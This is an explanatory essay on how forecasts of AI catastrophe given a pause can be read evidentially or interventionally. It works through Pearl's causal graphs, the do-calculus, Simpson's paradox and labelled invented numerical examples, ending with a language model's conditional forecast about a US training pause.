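# Evidential and interventional readings of AI catastrophe probabilities that are conditional on a policy

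## What two questions can "the risk given a pause" ask?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence are often conditional on a policy. For example, a forecaster might say, "Given a pause, I put the risk of AI catastrophe at 10 percent." A pause is a halt or limit on training or releasing the most capable AI systems. Proposals differ over who would impose it, how long it would last, and how it would be enforced. Some forecasters use "catastrophe" for a disaster costing a billion dollars and others for human extinction, so a figure means little until the forecaster specifies the outcome.

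Even after defining both terms, the forecaster may be answering either "What should I expect if I learn that a pause has happened?" or "What would happen if we imposed one?"

The answers can differ because companies and governments rarely stop profitable work for no reason. A likely reason for a pause is new evidence that AI is more dangerous than people had thought, such as a serious accident or a worrying test result. News of a pause would then also be evidence of that danger. Someone who hears only that a pause has begun might reasonably become more worried about catastrophe while believing that the pause itself makes everyone safer.

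The *evidential reading* of the forecast is the risk in the worlds where a pause occurs, for whatever reason. The *interventional reading* is the risk if somebody imposed a pause independently of what normally leads to one. Stating the difference exactly requires a little probability theory and causal diagrams.

### Conditional probability

A forecaster who puts 10 percent on an event without precedent is reporting a degree of belief. *What is "p(doom)"?*, a short explainer on AI risk, notes that a forecaster who says 20 percent does not mean that doom has come about in a fifth of comparable cases. Degrees of belief still have to follow the rules of arithmetic, so the probabilities of cases that cover every possibility and never overlap must add up to 100 percent.

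The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the degree of belief in B on the supposition that A is true. The formula is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A),

and it works whenever P(A) is above zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) has an example with coloured balls. Seventy percent of the balls are red and 60 percent of the red ones have a black spot, so the chance of picking a red ball with a spot is 42 percent. Going the other way, the formula divides 42 by 70 and recovers the 60 percent.

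If we picture a large number of equally likely worlds, P(B | A) is the share of the worlds where A is true in which B is also true. The number of worlds where A is false makes no difference. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a person is 90 percent sure that Sue will not get a job offer, and thinks it only 10 percent likely that she would decline one if she got it. Similarly, a forecaster who considers a pause very unlikely can hold any opinion about the risk given one.

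The philosopher Frank Ramsey described the mental procedure in 1929. He wrote that two people who argue about "If p, will q?" while doubting p are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and arguing about q on that basis. Ramsey left open how p came to be true, so they have to infer that from everything else they believe. For a pause, this means guessing its probable causes.

### Common causes and causal graphs

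Two events are correlated when learning of one changes the probability of the other. For example, a storm is more likely when a barometer reading is low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* explains that if a low reading raises the probability of a storm, then a storm also raises the probability of a low reading, so we can't tell from the correlation alone which of the two is the cause.

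Neither the barometer reading nor the storm causes the other. A drop in atmospheric pressure lowers the mercury and brings the storm, so pressure is their common cause. For someone asking whether barometers affect the weather, pressure is a confounder, because it makes the two correlate even though neither influences the other. Hans Reichenbach, who published an early and influential probabilistic theory of causation, noticed that such a correlation disappears once the common cause is known. If a sailor already knows the pressure, the barometer reading doesn't help them predict the storm any better.

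A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects. For the storm it looks like this:

barometer reading ← pressure → storm

Leaving out the arrow between the barometer and the storm amounts to claiming that neither affects the other. Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which variables the diagram includes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill, in which the knob controls the gas level, the gas level controls the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. If the diagram leaves out the gas level, an arrow can run straight from the knob to the flame.

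The same probabilities often fit more than one causal graph. Suppose X and Z are correlated, and the correlation vanishes once Y is known. Y could be a common cause of both, as pressure is in the barometer example, or X could cause Y and Y cause Z, or the chain could run in reverse. People draw the barometer's graph correctly because they know something about how barometers work, and they could find out more by tampering with one. A forecaster likewise needs beliefs about what causes what to work out the effect of a pause, because beliefs about how often pauses and catastrophes occur together are not enough.

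### Seeing a low reading and setting one

The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do() around a condition to mark that somebody has brought it about. P(storm | low reading) is the probability of a storm after a person sees a low barometer reading. P(storm | do(low reading)) is the probability after a person forces the mercury down by hand. The forced reading gives no information about the air pressure, because it depends only on what the person did.

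On the graph, an intervention deletes every arrow that points into the variable being set and leaves the others in place. If a cook pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, the flame no longer depends on the knob or the gas, so it no longer indicates where the knob is set. The arrow from the flame to the meat remains, so the meat still cooks.

Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski (2026), in *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*, give a numerical example of a similar case. Alice works in an office where the chance of a fire is 0.5 percent. A fire has a 98 percent chance of setting off the fire bell, which has a 15 percent chance of ringing without one. When Alice learns that the bell is ringing, her probability of a fire rises from 0.5 to 3.2 percent, and her probability of an evacuation rises from 16 to 98 percent. If she instead supposes that a malfunction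 set the bell off, independently of any fire, her probability of an evacuation still rises to 98 percent, because people respond to the bell whatever started it, but her probability of a fire stays at 0.5 percent.

A pause is more like the bell than the barometer. Moving the barometer's mercury doesn't change the weather, but a pause could well change what AI developers do, and therefore the risk. Like the bell, it may also be a sign of something else. P(catastrophe | pause) therefore combines the effect of the pause with whatever the forecaster learns about the world from the fact that it happened. P(catastrophe | do(pause)) includes the effect but leaves the forecaster's view of the underlying danger unchanged.

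A pause might also be evidence that governments are more competent or more willing to cooperate than the forecaster had assumed, in which case the evidential figure could be lower than the interventional one. If a coin toss decided whether to pause, the pause would not be evidence about the danger, and the two figures would be the same.

### What P(doom) leaves unstated

P(doom), the best-known number in this field, is written without an explicit condition. It is informal shorthand for the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. The expression began among online rationalists and AI researchers and reached a wider public in 2023. A person with a P(doom) of 20 percent thinks there is a 20 percent chance that such a catastrophe will happen, not a 20 percent chance that it is inevitable.

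People use "p(doom)" for several different quantities, which Isaac King (2024) lists in *Stop talking about p(doom)*. One is the probability that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, and another extends the period to 80 to 200 years. Others are conditional on somebody having already built an AI with general abilities, or a superintelligent one. People also disagree about which event counts as doom. In the discussion under the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, one commenter distinguishes AI takeover from human extinction and from the loss of all value in the future, and expects their probabilities to be quite different.

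Conditions about human behaviour are harder to spot. The post reproduces a thread by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about extinction risk from AI for two decades. His first objection is that "you want action-conditional doom". The post itself recommends separating the risk if people build superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, from the risk all things considered. On this view, the difficulty of the problem is a fairly different question from how competently humanity will handle it.

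An all-things-considered P(doom) already contains a forecast of how companies and governments will respond, including some chance that they pause. Two people can both give 20 percent when one thinks the technology is extremely dangerous and expects a strong response, and the other thinks it is moderately dangerous and expects hardly any. Although their figures match, they would probably disagree about how much a pause would help.

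One commenter objects to estimating the risk by assuming present techniques. The commenter argues that developers will be using different techniques by the time they can build superintelligence, so the estimate might be drastically too high, and that readers will keep mistaking it for a forecast of the current course.

Yudkowsky's phrase does not settle the matter either, since a risk "conditional on an action" can be read evidentially or interventionally. Another commenter comes closer, holding that the numbers worth discussing are mostly probabilities of a bad outcome given both a strategy for reducing the risk and some assumption about the hidden facts of misalignment, which is the failure of AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intended. Fixing the hidden facts works like looking up the pressure, because a forecaster who has already assumed how dangerous the systems are learns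 much less from news of a pause.

### "If a pause happens" and "if a pause were imposed"

English marks the difference between the two readings, though not reliably. Philosophers usually introduce it with a pair of sentences that Ernest Adams published in 1970. Anyone who knows that Kennedy was shot dead accepts "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did." The sentence "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is much harder to believe, because it requires something like a second gunman waiting in case Oswald failed. Grammarians call the first sentence an indicative conditional and the second a subjunctive one.

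Eva and Hartmann, in *The Logic of Partial Supposition*, connect grammatical mood to two ways of supposing. To suppose something in the indicative mood is to revise one's beliefs as if one had learned it was true. To suppose it in the subjunctive mood is to revise them as if a "local miracle" or an ideal intervention had made it true. We expect a storm if we suppose in the indicative mood that a barometer reads low, but not if we suppose it in the subjunctive mood, because then someone has tampered with the instrument. If we instead suppose that atmospheric pressure is low, we expect a storm in both moods, because pressure affects the weather however it came to be low.

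Theories of rational choice divide in the same way. According to *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), evidential theorists evaluate an act by supposing it in the indicative, "matter-of-fact" mode, while causal theorists suppose it subjunctively. Similarly, "if a pause happens, how likely is catastrophe?" suggests the evidential reading, and "if a pause were imposed, how likely would catastrophe be?" suggests the interventional one.

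A pause lies in the future, and philosophers disagree about whether conditionals about the future are indicative or subjunctive. The encyclopedia's entry on indicative conditionals gives the example of a person who warns, "If you go in you will get hurt," and who says after the roof has collapsed, "If you had gone in you would have got hurt. I told you so." Because the step from "will" to "would" is so easy, some philosophers class "if ... will" sentences with the subjunctives, although the entry keeps them with the indicatives, as is traditional.

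Dudman, in *Classifying ‘conditionals’*, argues against the tradition by moving the Kennedy case to before the shooting. Once we know that someone shot Kennedy, we can conclude that if Oswald didn't, someone else did. But before the shooting, a conspirator who expects Oswald to shoot, in a plot with no reserve gunman, can be sure that someone will shoot Kennedy and still deny that if Oswald doesn't, someone else will. "If there is a pause, the risk will be 10 percent" has the same disputed form as the conditional the conspirator denies, and a listener could read it as evidential or interventional.

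A subjunctive verb doesn't guarantee a causal meaning either. Gebharter and colleagues give the example "if the flag had been up, the King would have been in the castle." Nobody who says this thinks that raising the flag brings the King home. An indicative verb can also have a causal meaning. According to the entry on causal models, Pearl takes do() claims to be indicative, about interventions that people actually perform, and keeps the subjunctive for hypothetical ones. A forecaster who wants the interventional answer would do better to describe how the pause comes about than to rely on the form of the verb.

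Pearl's subjunctive belongs to a third question, the *counterfactual reading*: what would the risk have been under another policy, given what governments actually did about a pause and what followed? Answering it means using evidence from the actual world to estimate the risk in a world where people chose differently.

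## How can one set of beliefs give two different risks?

A forecaster can hold one consistent set of beliefs about AI and still get 22.3 percent from the evidential reading of "the risk given a pause" and 8.4 percent from the interventional one. Both figures come from an invented example with three variables (alarm, pause and catastrophe) and are not estimates of the real risk. An alarm is evidence that AI is more dangerous than people had thought. The pause and the catastrophe can have any fixed definition. For example, the pause could be a two-year, government-enforced halt on training the most capable systems, and the catastrophe could be an AI disaster that kills a million people.

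The forecaster gives an alarm a 20 percent chance. Governments have a 50 percent chance of pausing if there is an alarm and a 5 percent chance if there isn't. After an alarm, the risk of catastrophe is 50 percent without a pause and 30 percent with one. With no alarm, it is 5 percent without a pause and 3 percent with one. So the forecaster believes a pause removes 40 percent of the risk with or without an alarm.

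Across 10,000 equally likely worlds, these beliefs give the following counts.

| | Worlds | Catastrophes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, pause | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Alarm, no pause | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| No alarm, pause | 400 | 12 | 3% |
| No alarm, no pause | 7,600 | 380 | 5% |

For the evidential reading, we keep only the worlds with a pause. Of these 1,400 worlds, 312 end in catastrophe, so P(catastrophe | pause) is 22.3 percent. Of the 8,600 worlds without a pause, 880 end in catastrophe, which is 10.2 percent. The pause appears to more than double the risk because 71 percent of the worlds with a pause also have an alarm, compared with 12 percent of the worlds without a pause.

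For the interventional reading, we impose a pause in all 10,000 worlds. An alarm still occurs in 2,000 of them, because the pause comes too late to change whether one occurs. Catastrophe follows in 30 percent of those worlds, or 600, and in 3 percent of the other 8,000, or 240. That makes 840 catastrophes, so P(catastrophe | do(pause)) is 8.4 percent. If we instead prevent a pause in every world, there are 1,000 catastrophes after an alarm and 400 without one, so the risk is 14 percent. Imposing the pause therefore cuts the risk by 40 percent, as the forecaster believed.

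Without assuming any particular policy, the forecaster puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 11.9 percent, because 1,192 of the 10,000 worlds end in one. This is below 14 percent because governments already pause in half of the worlds with an alarm, where a pause prevents the most catastrophes.

### Intervening on a structural causal model

*Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) begins with a similar problem in agriculture. Farmers fumigate their soil to kill eelworms and grow more oats. Which plots they choose to treat depends on how bad the eelworms were the year before. Last year's eelworms also predict this year's, so the treated plots would differ from the untreated ones even if the fumigant did nothing.

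Pearl analyses such cases with a structural causal model. An equation gives each variable's value as a function of its direct causes and a random disturbance, which stands for all the influences the model leaves out. The equals sign means "is determined by", so the equation for oat yields can't be rearranged to make the yield a cause of the eelworms.

One set of equations that fits the running example uses three independent random numbers between 0 and 1, called u₁, u₂ and u₃:

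- An alarm occurs if u₁ is below 0.2.
- A pause occurs if u₂ is below 0.5 when there is an alarm, or below 0.05 when there is none.
- A catastrophe occurs if u₃ is below the risk for that combination of alarm and pause.

Suppose u₁ is 0.1, u₂ is 0.7 and u₃ is 0.4. There is an alarm, because u₁ is below 0.2. Governments don't pause, because u₂ is above 0.5. The risk is then 50 percent, and there is a catastrophe, because u₃ is below 0.5.

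To impose a pause, we replace the equation for the pause with "a pause occurs". We keep the equations for alarm and catastrophe, and the same random numbers. There is still an alarm, but the risk is now 30 percent, and there is no catastrophe because 0.4 is above 0.3. Repeating this for every possible draw of the three numbers gives the 8.4 percent. Pearl credits Strotz and Wold (1960) with first describing an intervention as "wiping out" an equation.

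The causal graph follows from the equations, with an arrow into each variable from everything in its equation except the disturbance:

pause ← alarm → catastrophe, and pause → catastrophe

Deleting the equation for the pause removes the arrow from alarm to pause and leaves the other two.

The method assumes that we can change one equation without changing the others. In the running example, this means that an imposed pause lowers the risk by as much as a pause that governments would have chosen anyway. A forecaster might doubt this because, for example, companies may be less willing to comply with a halt they didn't expect.

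The arrow from alarm to catastrophe is a simplification. More realistically, some underlying danger in the technology causes both the worrying test result and the catastrophe, and governments respond to the result because they can't see the danger directly. The simpler graph still gives the right answer for do(pause), and the back-door criterion below shows why. It would give the wrong answer for do(alarm), since faking a test result would not make AI more dangerous.

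### Where the two calculations differ

The probability of any complete description of a world is the product of one factor for each variable, conditional on its direct causes. In the running example,

P(alarm, pause, catastrophe) = P(alarm) × P(pause | alarm) × P(catastrophe | alarm, pause).

With all three events occurring, this is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03, which matches the 300 worlds in the table. When somebody imposes a pause, its probability no longer depends on the alarm, so we drop the middle factor:

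P(alarm, catastrophe | do(pause)) = P(alarm) × P(catastrophe | alarm, pause).

This is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 600 worlds. The shortened product is called the truncated factorisation. Huang and Valtorta (2006), in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, give the version for any number of variables. We multiply the factors for every variable that nobody has set, and give probability zero to any world where a set variable has a value other than the one it was set to.

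Adding up the cases with and without an alarm gives the interventional risk:

P(catastrophe | do(pause)) = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.03 × 0.8 = 0.084.

The evidential risk uses the same two risks, 0.3 and 0.03, but weights them by how likely an alarm is once we know that a pause has happened:

P(catastrophe | pause) = 0.3 × 0.714 + 0.03 × 0.286 = 0.223.

The only difference is the weight on alarm, which is 20 percent in the first calculation and 71.4 percent in the second. For a confounder with two values, we can write the gap between the readings as a product:

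P(catastrophe | pause) − P(catastrophe | do(pause)) = (0.3 − 0.03) × (0.714 − 0.2) = 0.139.

The first bracket is how much an alarm changes the risk under a pause. The second is how much learning of a pause raises the probability of an alarm. If either is zero, the two readings give the same risk. A forecaster who thinks that an alarm would be weak evidence of danger, or that governments would pause for reasons unrelated to an alarm, should expect only a small gap between the readings.

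The gap also disappears for someone who already knows whether there has been an alarm. After an alarm, the risk on either reading is 30 percent with a pause and 50 percent without one, because in this model the pause provides no further evidence about the underlying danger. When the gap remains, evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about which reading should guide a choice.

### Simpson's paradox

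The running example is a case of Simpson's paradox. A pause is associated with lower risk both in worlds with an alarm and in worlds without one, but with higher risk across all worlds combined.

*Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) illustrates the reversal with a drug trial. Of the patients who took the drug, 50 percent recovered, compared with 40 percent of those who didn't. But among men, 60 percent recovered with the drug and 70 percent without it, and among women, 20 percent recovered with it and 30 percent without it. The drug seemed to help overall because men were more likely to take it and also more likely to recover with or without it. Sex plays the same role in this trial as the alarm does in the running example, except that it makes a harmful treatment look helpful, whereas the alarm makes a helpful one look harmful.

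Edward Simpson wrote about the problem in 1951, although other statisticians had noticed similar effects around 1900. The reversal is a fact about proportions and isn't contradictory. According to Pearl, people find it paradoxical because they read the percentages causally, and a drug that harms both men and women can't be good for people in general.

That intuition is correct for interventions. According to Pearl's "sure-thing" theorem (*Causality*, 2009), an action that makes an event more probable in every subgroup also makes it more probable in the whole population, as long as the action doesn't change the relative sizes of the subgroups. The same holds for an action that makes an event less probable. Imposing a pause lowers the risk with an alarm and without one, and it doesn't change how often alarms occur, so it must lower the risk overall. Learning that a pause has happened does change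 how probable an alarm is, so the theorem doesn't apply to the evidential figures.

Someone who used those figures to choose a policy would favour a pause if they learned that there had been an alarm, and also if they learned that there had not, but would oppose one while they didn't know. Pearl quotes the statistician Melvin Novick, who described the same pattern in a medical example and called the conclusion ridiculous.

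The correlation can also disappear rather than reverse. Suppose governments pause after an alarm only 12.5 percent of the time. With everything else as before, the evidential risk is 13.4 percent with or without a pause, but imposing a pause would still cut the risk from 14 to 8.4 percent. A forecaster who gives the same conditional risk for both policies may therefore believe that a pause would be very effective. In *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, Papineau (2025) discusses cases where a cause and its effect show no correlation because two influences cancel. He considers exact cancelling a freak coincidence but approximate cancelling a real danger for empirical researchers.

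### When a pause is good news

The bias can run in the other direction. Suppose that some governments are competent, and that competent governments are better both at agreeing on a pause and at keeping AI safe in other ways. Suppose also that the pause itself does nothing. The graph is

pause ← competent government → catastrophe,

with no arrow from pause to catastrophe. The forecaster puts 30 percent on competent government. The chance of a pause is 50 percent if government is competent and 5 percent if it isn't. The risk of catastrophe is 5 percent under competent government and 20 percent otherwise, with or without a pause.

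Out of 10,000 worlds, 1,850 have a pause, and competent governments run 1,500 of those. Catastrophe occurs in 75 of those 1,500 worlds and in 70 of the other 350, so the risk given a pause is 145 out of 1,850, or 7.8 percent. Of the 8,150 worlds without a pause, 1,405 end in catastrophe, which is 17.2 percent. The pause seems to have cut the risk by more than half.

Imposing a pause would not make any government more competent, so 3,000 worlds would still have a risk of 5 percent and 7,000 a risk of 20 percent, for a total of 1,550 catastrophes. Preventing every pause would give the same total, so the interventional risk is 15.5 percent either way.

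| | Given a pause | Given no pause | Pause imposed | Pause prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm example | 22.3% | 10.2% | 8.4% | 14.0% |
| Competence example | 7.8% | 17.2% | 15.5% | 15.5% |

A single forecast could involve both kinds of confounder, one raising the evidential figure and the other lowering it. We then can't tell from that figure alone whether it is above or below the interventional one.

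### The back-door criterion

In the alarm example, we looked at the worlds with and without an alarm separately, then averaged the two risks using the overall probability of an alarm. Statisticians call this adjusting for alarm. Choosing what to adjust for is harder when the graph has more variables, and adjusting for the wrong one can create bias.

Pearl's 1995 paper gives a test. A path is any route through the graph from one variable to another, whichever way its arrows point. The pause influences the catastrophe through paths that begin with an arrow out of the pause. Paths that begin with an arrow into the pause, such as pause ← alarm → catastrophe, carry correlation but not the pause's influence. Pearl calls these back-door paths.

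Most variables on a path block it when we hold them fixed. Holding alarm fixed blocks pause ← alarm → catastrophe, just as knowing the air pressure removes the correlation between a barometer and a storm. But a collider, a variable with two arrows on the path pointing into it, blocks the path until we hold it or one of its effects fixed. Pearl's 2013 article gives the example of two independent coin tosses. Knowing one result doesn't help us predict the other, but if a witness says that at least one coin landed tails and we learn that the first landed heads, we can infer that the second landed tails.

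A set of variables Z satisfies the back-door criterion if it contains no effects of the policy and blocks every back-door path from the policy to the outcome. Writing x for the policy and y for the outcome, we then have the back-door adjustment formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z).

The sum runs over all the possible values z of the variables in Z. In the running example, these are "alarm" and "no alarm".

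The criterion also explains why the simplified graph works for do(pause). If a hidden danger causes both the alarm and the catastrophe, the back-door path is

pause ← alarm ← danger → catastrophe.

Holding alarm fixed blocks the path that links policy to catastrophe through their common cause, the danger, even though nobody can observe the danger itself. This works only if the danger influences governments solely through alarm. If ministers also have secret briefings about the danger, those briefings create a second path, and adjusting for alarm removes only part of the bias.

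Press coverage of AI shows how an adjustment can do harm. Suppose that political pressure causes both pauses and press coverage, that danger causes both press coverage and catastrophes, and that nothing else connects the pause to the danger. The back-door path is

pause ← political pressure → press coverage ← danger → catastrophe.

Political pressure and danger can both cause press coverage, so coverage is a collider. The path through it from the pause to catastrophe is therefore already blocked, and the evidential risk equals the interventional one. If an analyst compares only worlds with heavy coverage, a pause suggests that political pressure caused the coverage. Danger then seems less likely, and the pause looks safer than it is. Adjusting for everything that happened before the pause doesn't prevent this mistake, because the coverage may well have come before the pause too.

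### The do-calculus

The back-door formula works for many graphs, but not all. Pearl's 1995 paper also contains three general rules, called the do-calculus, for turning a probability that contains a do() into one that doesn't. Pearl restates them compactly in *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012). Here x, y, z and w are values of four separate sets of variables, X, Y, Z and W, and any of X, Z and W may be empty except the one a rule acts on. Two sets are separated, given some others, if every path between the two is blocked when those others are held fixed.

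**Rule 1** lets us add or remove an observation:

P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w),

if X and W separate Y from Z in the graph after we delete all arrows into X.

**Rule 2** lets us exchange an intervention for an observation:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w),

if X and W separate Y from Z after we delete all arrows into X and all arrows out of Z.

**Rule 3** lets us add or remove an intervention:

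P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w),

if X and W separate Y from Z after we delete all arrows into X and all arrows into Z(W). Z(W) means the variables in Z that are not causes, direct or indirect, of anything in W once the arrows into X are gone.

Deleting the arrows into X represents the intervention we have already made. In rule 2, deleting the arrows out of Z removes its causal influence on Y, so only back-door paths remain. If these are all blocked, seeing z and setting z have the same implications for Y. In rule 3, deleting the arrows into Z leaves only the paths through which an intervention on Z could affect Y. If these are all blocked, the intervention doesn't change Y.

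We can use the rules to derive the adjustment formula for the running example. Ordinary probability theory lets us split the interventional risk by whether there is an alarm, writing a for each of the two possibilities:

P(catastrophe | do(pause)) = Σ P(catastrophe | do(pause), a) P(a | do(pause)).

Both factors on the right still contain do(pause). We start with P(a | do(pause)), the probability of an alarm when somebody imposes a pause. To apply rule 3, we delete the arrow from alarm to pause. The only remaining path between the two is alarm → catastrophe ← pause. Catastrophe is a collider on that path and we are not holding it fixed, so the path is blocked. Rule 3 then gives

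P(a | do(pause)) = P(a).

For the other factor, P(catastrophe | do(pause), a), we apply rule 2 and delete the arrow from pause to catastrophe. What remains is pause ← alarm → catastrophe, and since we are holding alarm fixed, this path is blocked too. Rule 2 gives

P(catastrophe | do(pause), a) = P(catastrophe | pause, a).

Putting the two results into the sum yields the back-door formula:

P(catastrophe | do(pause)) = Σ P(catastrophe | pause, a) P(a).

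Every probability on the right is one that the forecaster stated at the start, and the answer is again 8.4 percent.

We can't use rule 2 to replace do(pause) with pause straight away, because the path pause ← alarm → catastrophe is open unless alarm is held fixed. If there were no such path, the replacement would be valid and the two readings would agree. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, state more generally that seeing and setting a variable give the same probability for an outcome whenever every open path between the variable and the outcome starts with an arrow out of the variable. A pause decided by coin toss meets this condition because nothing else in the graph has an arrow into it.

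The derivation didn't need rule 1, and Huang and Valtorta prove that no derivation does. Whenever rule 1 would let us remove an observation, we can instead use rule 2 to turn it into an intervention and rule 3 to remove the intervention.

### What happens when the confounder is missing

Suppose the forecaster publishes only three numbers: a 14 percent chance of a pause, a 22.3 percent risk given a pause, and a 10.2 percent risk given no pause. Readers don't know what the forecaster believes about alarms, so they are like a statistician whose data lack an important confounder.

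An interventional probability is *identifiable* if the causal graph and the probabilities of the observed variables determine its value. We can show that it isn't identifiable by finding two models that have the same graph and the same observed probabilities but disagree about the intervention. The running example is one such model. In the other, a hidden variable can still affect both the pause and the catastrophe, but its influence is negligible, and the pause itself raises the risk from 10.2 to 22.3 percent. Both models produce the three published numbers, but imposing a pause leads to a risk of 8.4 percent in the running example and 22.3 percent in the other model.

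Pearl calls this graph a bow pattern because a hidden common cause arches over the arrow from policy to outcome. The hidden cause could account for any part of the correlation, however strong the correlation is. More data would not help, since the problem remains even when we know the observed probabilities exactly.

Readers can still put limits on the interventional risk. Imposing a pause would change nothing in the 1,400 worlds that already have one, 312 of which end in catastrophe. Its effect in the other 8,600 worlds is unknown. If it prevented every catastrophe there, 312 worlds in total would end in catastrophe, and if it caused one in every world, 8,912 would. The interventional risk could therefore be anything from 3.1 to 89.1 percent. By the same reasoning, the risk with every pause prevented is between 8.8 and 22.8 percent. The two ranges overlap, so readers can't tell from the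 published numbers whether the pause helps or harms.

Sometimes a further observed variable can rescue the calculation even though the confounder stays hidden. Pearl's example is smoking, in a world where an unknown gene might cause both a craving for nicotine and lung cancer. If smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, and the gene has no direct influence on the tar, an analyst can estimate the effect of smoking on tar and the effect of tar on cancer separately, then combine them. Pearl calls this the front-door criterion. With x for the policy, z for the intermediate variable and y for the outcome, the formula is

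P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(z | x) Σ P(y | x′, z) P(x′).

The outer sum runs over the values of z. The inner sum runs over all values x′ of the policy and is a back-door adjustment for the effect of z on y.

For a pause, the intermediate variable might be the amount of computing power that companies use to train advanced systems. The front-door criterion would then require the pause to affect the risk only through that amount, and alarms to affect that amount only by leading to pauses. Neither condition is very plausible, because a pause might also give safety researchers time to catch up, and an alarm might lead a company to cut back its training before any government required it.

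### How far the rules reach

When Pearl published the do-calculus, he left open whether its three rules could derive every identifiable effect. Two teams independently proved in 2006 that they can. *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2006) gives a graphical condition that holds exactly when an effect is identifiable, and an algorithm that computes the effect whenever the condition holds. Huang and Valtorta used a different algorithm and showed that each of its steps follows from the rules and ordinary probability theory. Since their algorithm produces a formula for every identifiable effect, the rules can derive one too.

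Mathematicians call such a set of rules complete. If no sequence of steps removes the do() from an expression, then two models exist that fit the same graph and the same observed probabilities but give different answers. In their 2008 paper, Shpitser and Pearl describe the structure that every such failure involves, which they call a hedge. The bow pattern is the simplest hedge.

The proofs assume that the analyst knows the full joint distribution of the observed variables, which gives the probability of every combination of their values. The results also extend to some kinds of experimental data. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) confirms these results but shows that completeness fails when the analyst has only an arbitrary collection of partial distributions. Its counterexample has four observed variables and one hidden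 one. The joint probabilities of three pairs of variables determine those of another pair, but the rules of do-calculus and standard probability steps are not enough to derive them.

This limit could matter for forecasts, because separate forecasts often cover different parts of a question. One survey might ask how likely a pause is after an alarm, and another how likely a catastrophe is after a pause, while nobody states the joint probability of all three events. If an analyst tried and failed to derive the effect of a pause from those answers, the failure alone would not show that the effect can't be derived from them.

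### Choosing the graph for an event that happens once

A statistician studying eelworms can count them, treat more plots, or randomise the fumigant, but a forecaster has no comparable record of AI pauses and whether catastrophe followed. The probabilities in the running example are the forecaster's degrees of belief, and the graph represents the forecaster's beliefs about what causes what. The forecaster has to supply these beliefs, and can then use the do-calculus to derive an answer about a pause from them.

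This limit applies even to ordinary data. In *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, Pearl writes that the results rest on the causal assumptions in the graph, which observational studies usually can't test. The paper aims to determine whether a given set of assumptions is enough to answer a causal question, not whether the assumptions are true.

*Subjective causal networks and indeterminate suppositional credences* examines an interpretation of causal models that suits forecasts better. On this interpretation, the graph represents the causal structure a person believes in, and the interventional probabilities are that person's degrees of belief supposing that somebody intervenes. Forecasters can then state their graph just as they state their probabilities, and they can be wrong about either.

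Reversing one arrow in the running example changes whether a pause lowers or raises the risk. Suppose another forecaster agrees with every number in the table but thinks that pauses cause alarms. On this view, a pause drives the most ambitious work into secret projects with poor safeguards, and their accidents are the alarms. The graph now has arrows from pause to alarm, from alarm to catastrophe and from pause to catastrophe. No arrow points into the pause, so there are no back-door paths and nothing to adjust for. Imposing a pause leads to a risk of 22.3 percent, and preventing one leads to 10.2 percent. The two forecasters assign the same probability to every combination of alarm, pause and catastrophe, but one thinks that a pause cuts the risk by 40 percent and the other thinks that it more than doubles it.

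Dates would help to settle this dispute. If the alarm came first, the pause didn't cause it. But the press coverage example shows that dates aren't always enough, and a forecaster looking ahead doesn't have them yet. Papineau points to a similar difficulty for causal claims about single cases in general. Choosing a model for a particular situation means treating everything outside the model as fixed background, and philosophers disagree about how far anything beyond practical convenience makes one model the right choice.

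The definition of an intervention cannot supply the missing beliefs either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains, writers such as Pearl define an intervention in causal terms, so they give up on reducing causal claims to non-causal ones. A forecaster must already have a view of what usually causes a pause before deciding what counts as imposing one independently of those causes.

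The two forecasters who disagree about the direction of causation would have to argue about mechanisms. They could look at how governments responded to past accidents in other industries, or at whether earlier bans led people to continue dangerous work in secret. These cases differ from an AI pause in many ways, and deciding which are similar enough to count also takes judgment.

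## What do published forecasts conditional on AI policy measure?

In September 2026, a forecaster at FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasting tools, took the role of a senior US policymaker deciding whether to back a pause on training the most capable AI systems. *Introducing Decision Forecasts* reports that the forecaster asked Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic language model, for the chance that an AI-caused event would do more than a billion dollars of damage. The model estimated about 62 percent if the US legislated the pause before the end of 2026, and about 8 percent if it didn't.

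The model's written rationale doesn't support a causal reading of these figures, in which a pause would make such a disaster nearly eight times as likely. The model gave the law only a 1.5 percent chance, because a Republican Congress and an executive in favour of faster AI development would have to reverse their position within weeks. A world where they did so would be "overwhelmingly a world reached through a shock", and the same shock would make expensive damage likely. The causal graph is the same as in the running example, with a shock in place of the alarm.

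Both forecasts are compatible with a pause that reduces the risk. Suppose that 2,000 out of 100,000 equally likely worlds have a shock, and that Congress passes a pause in 1,400 of them and in 100 of the other 98,000. After a shock, the risk of a billion-dollar disaster is 88 percent without a pause and 66 percent with one. Without a shock, those risks are 7.5 percent and 5.6 percent. These invented numbers reproduce the model's figures: a 1.5 percent chance of a pause, a 62 percent risk given one, and an 8 percent risk otherwise. But the risk would be 9.1 percent if no world had a pause and 6.8 percent if every world had one.

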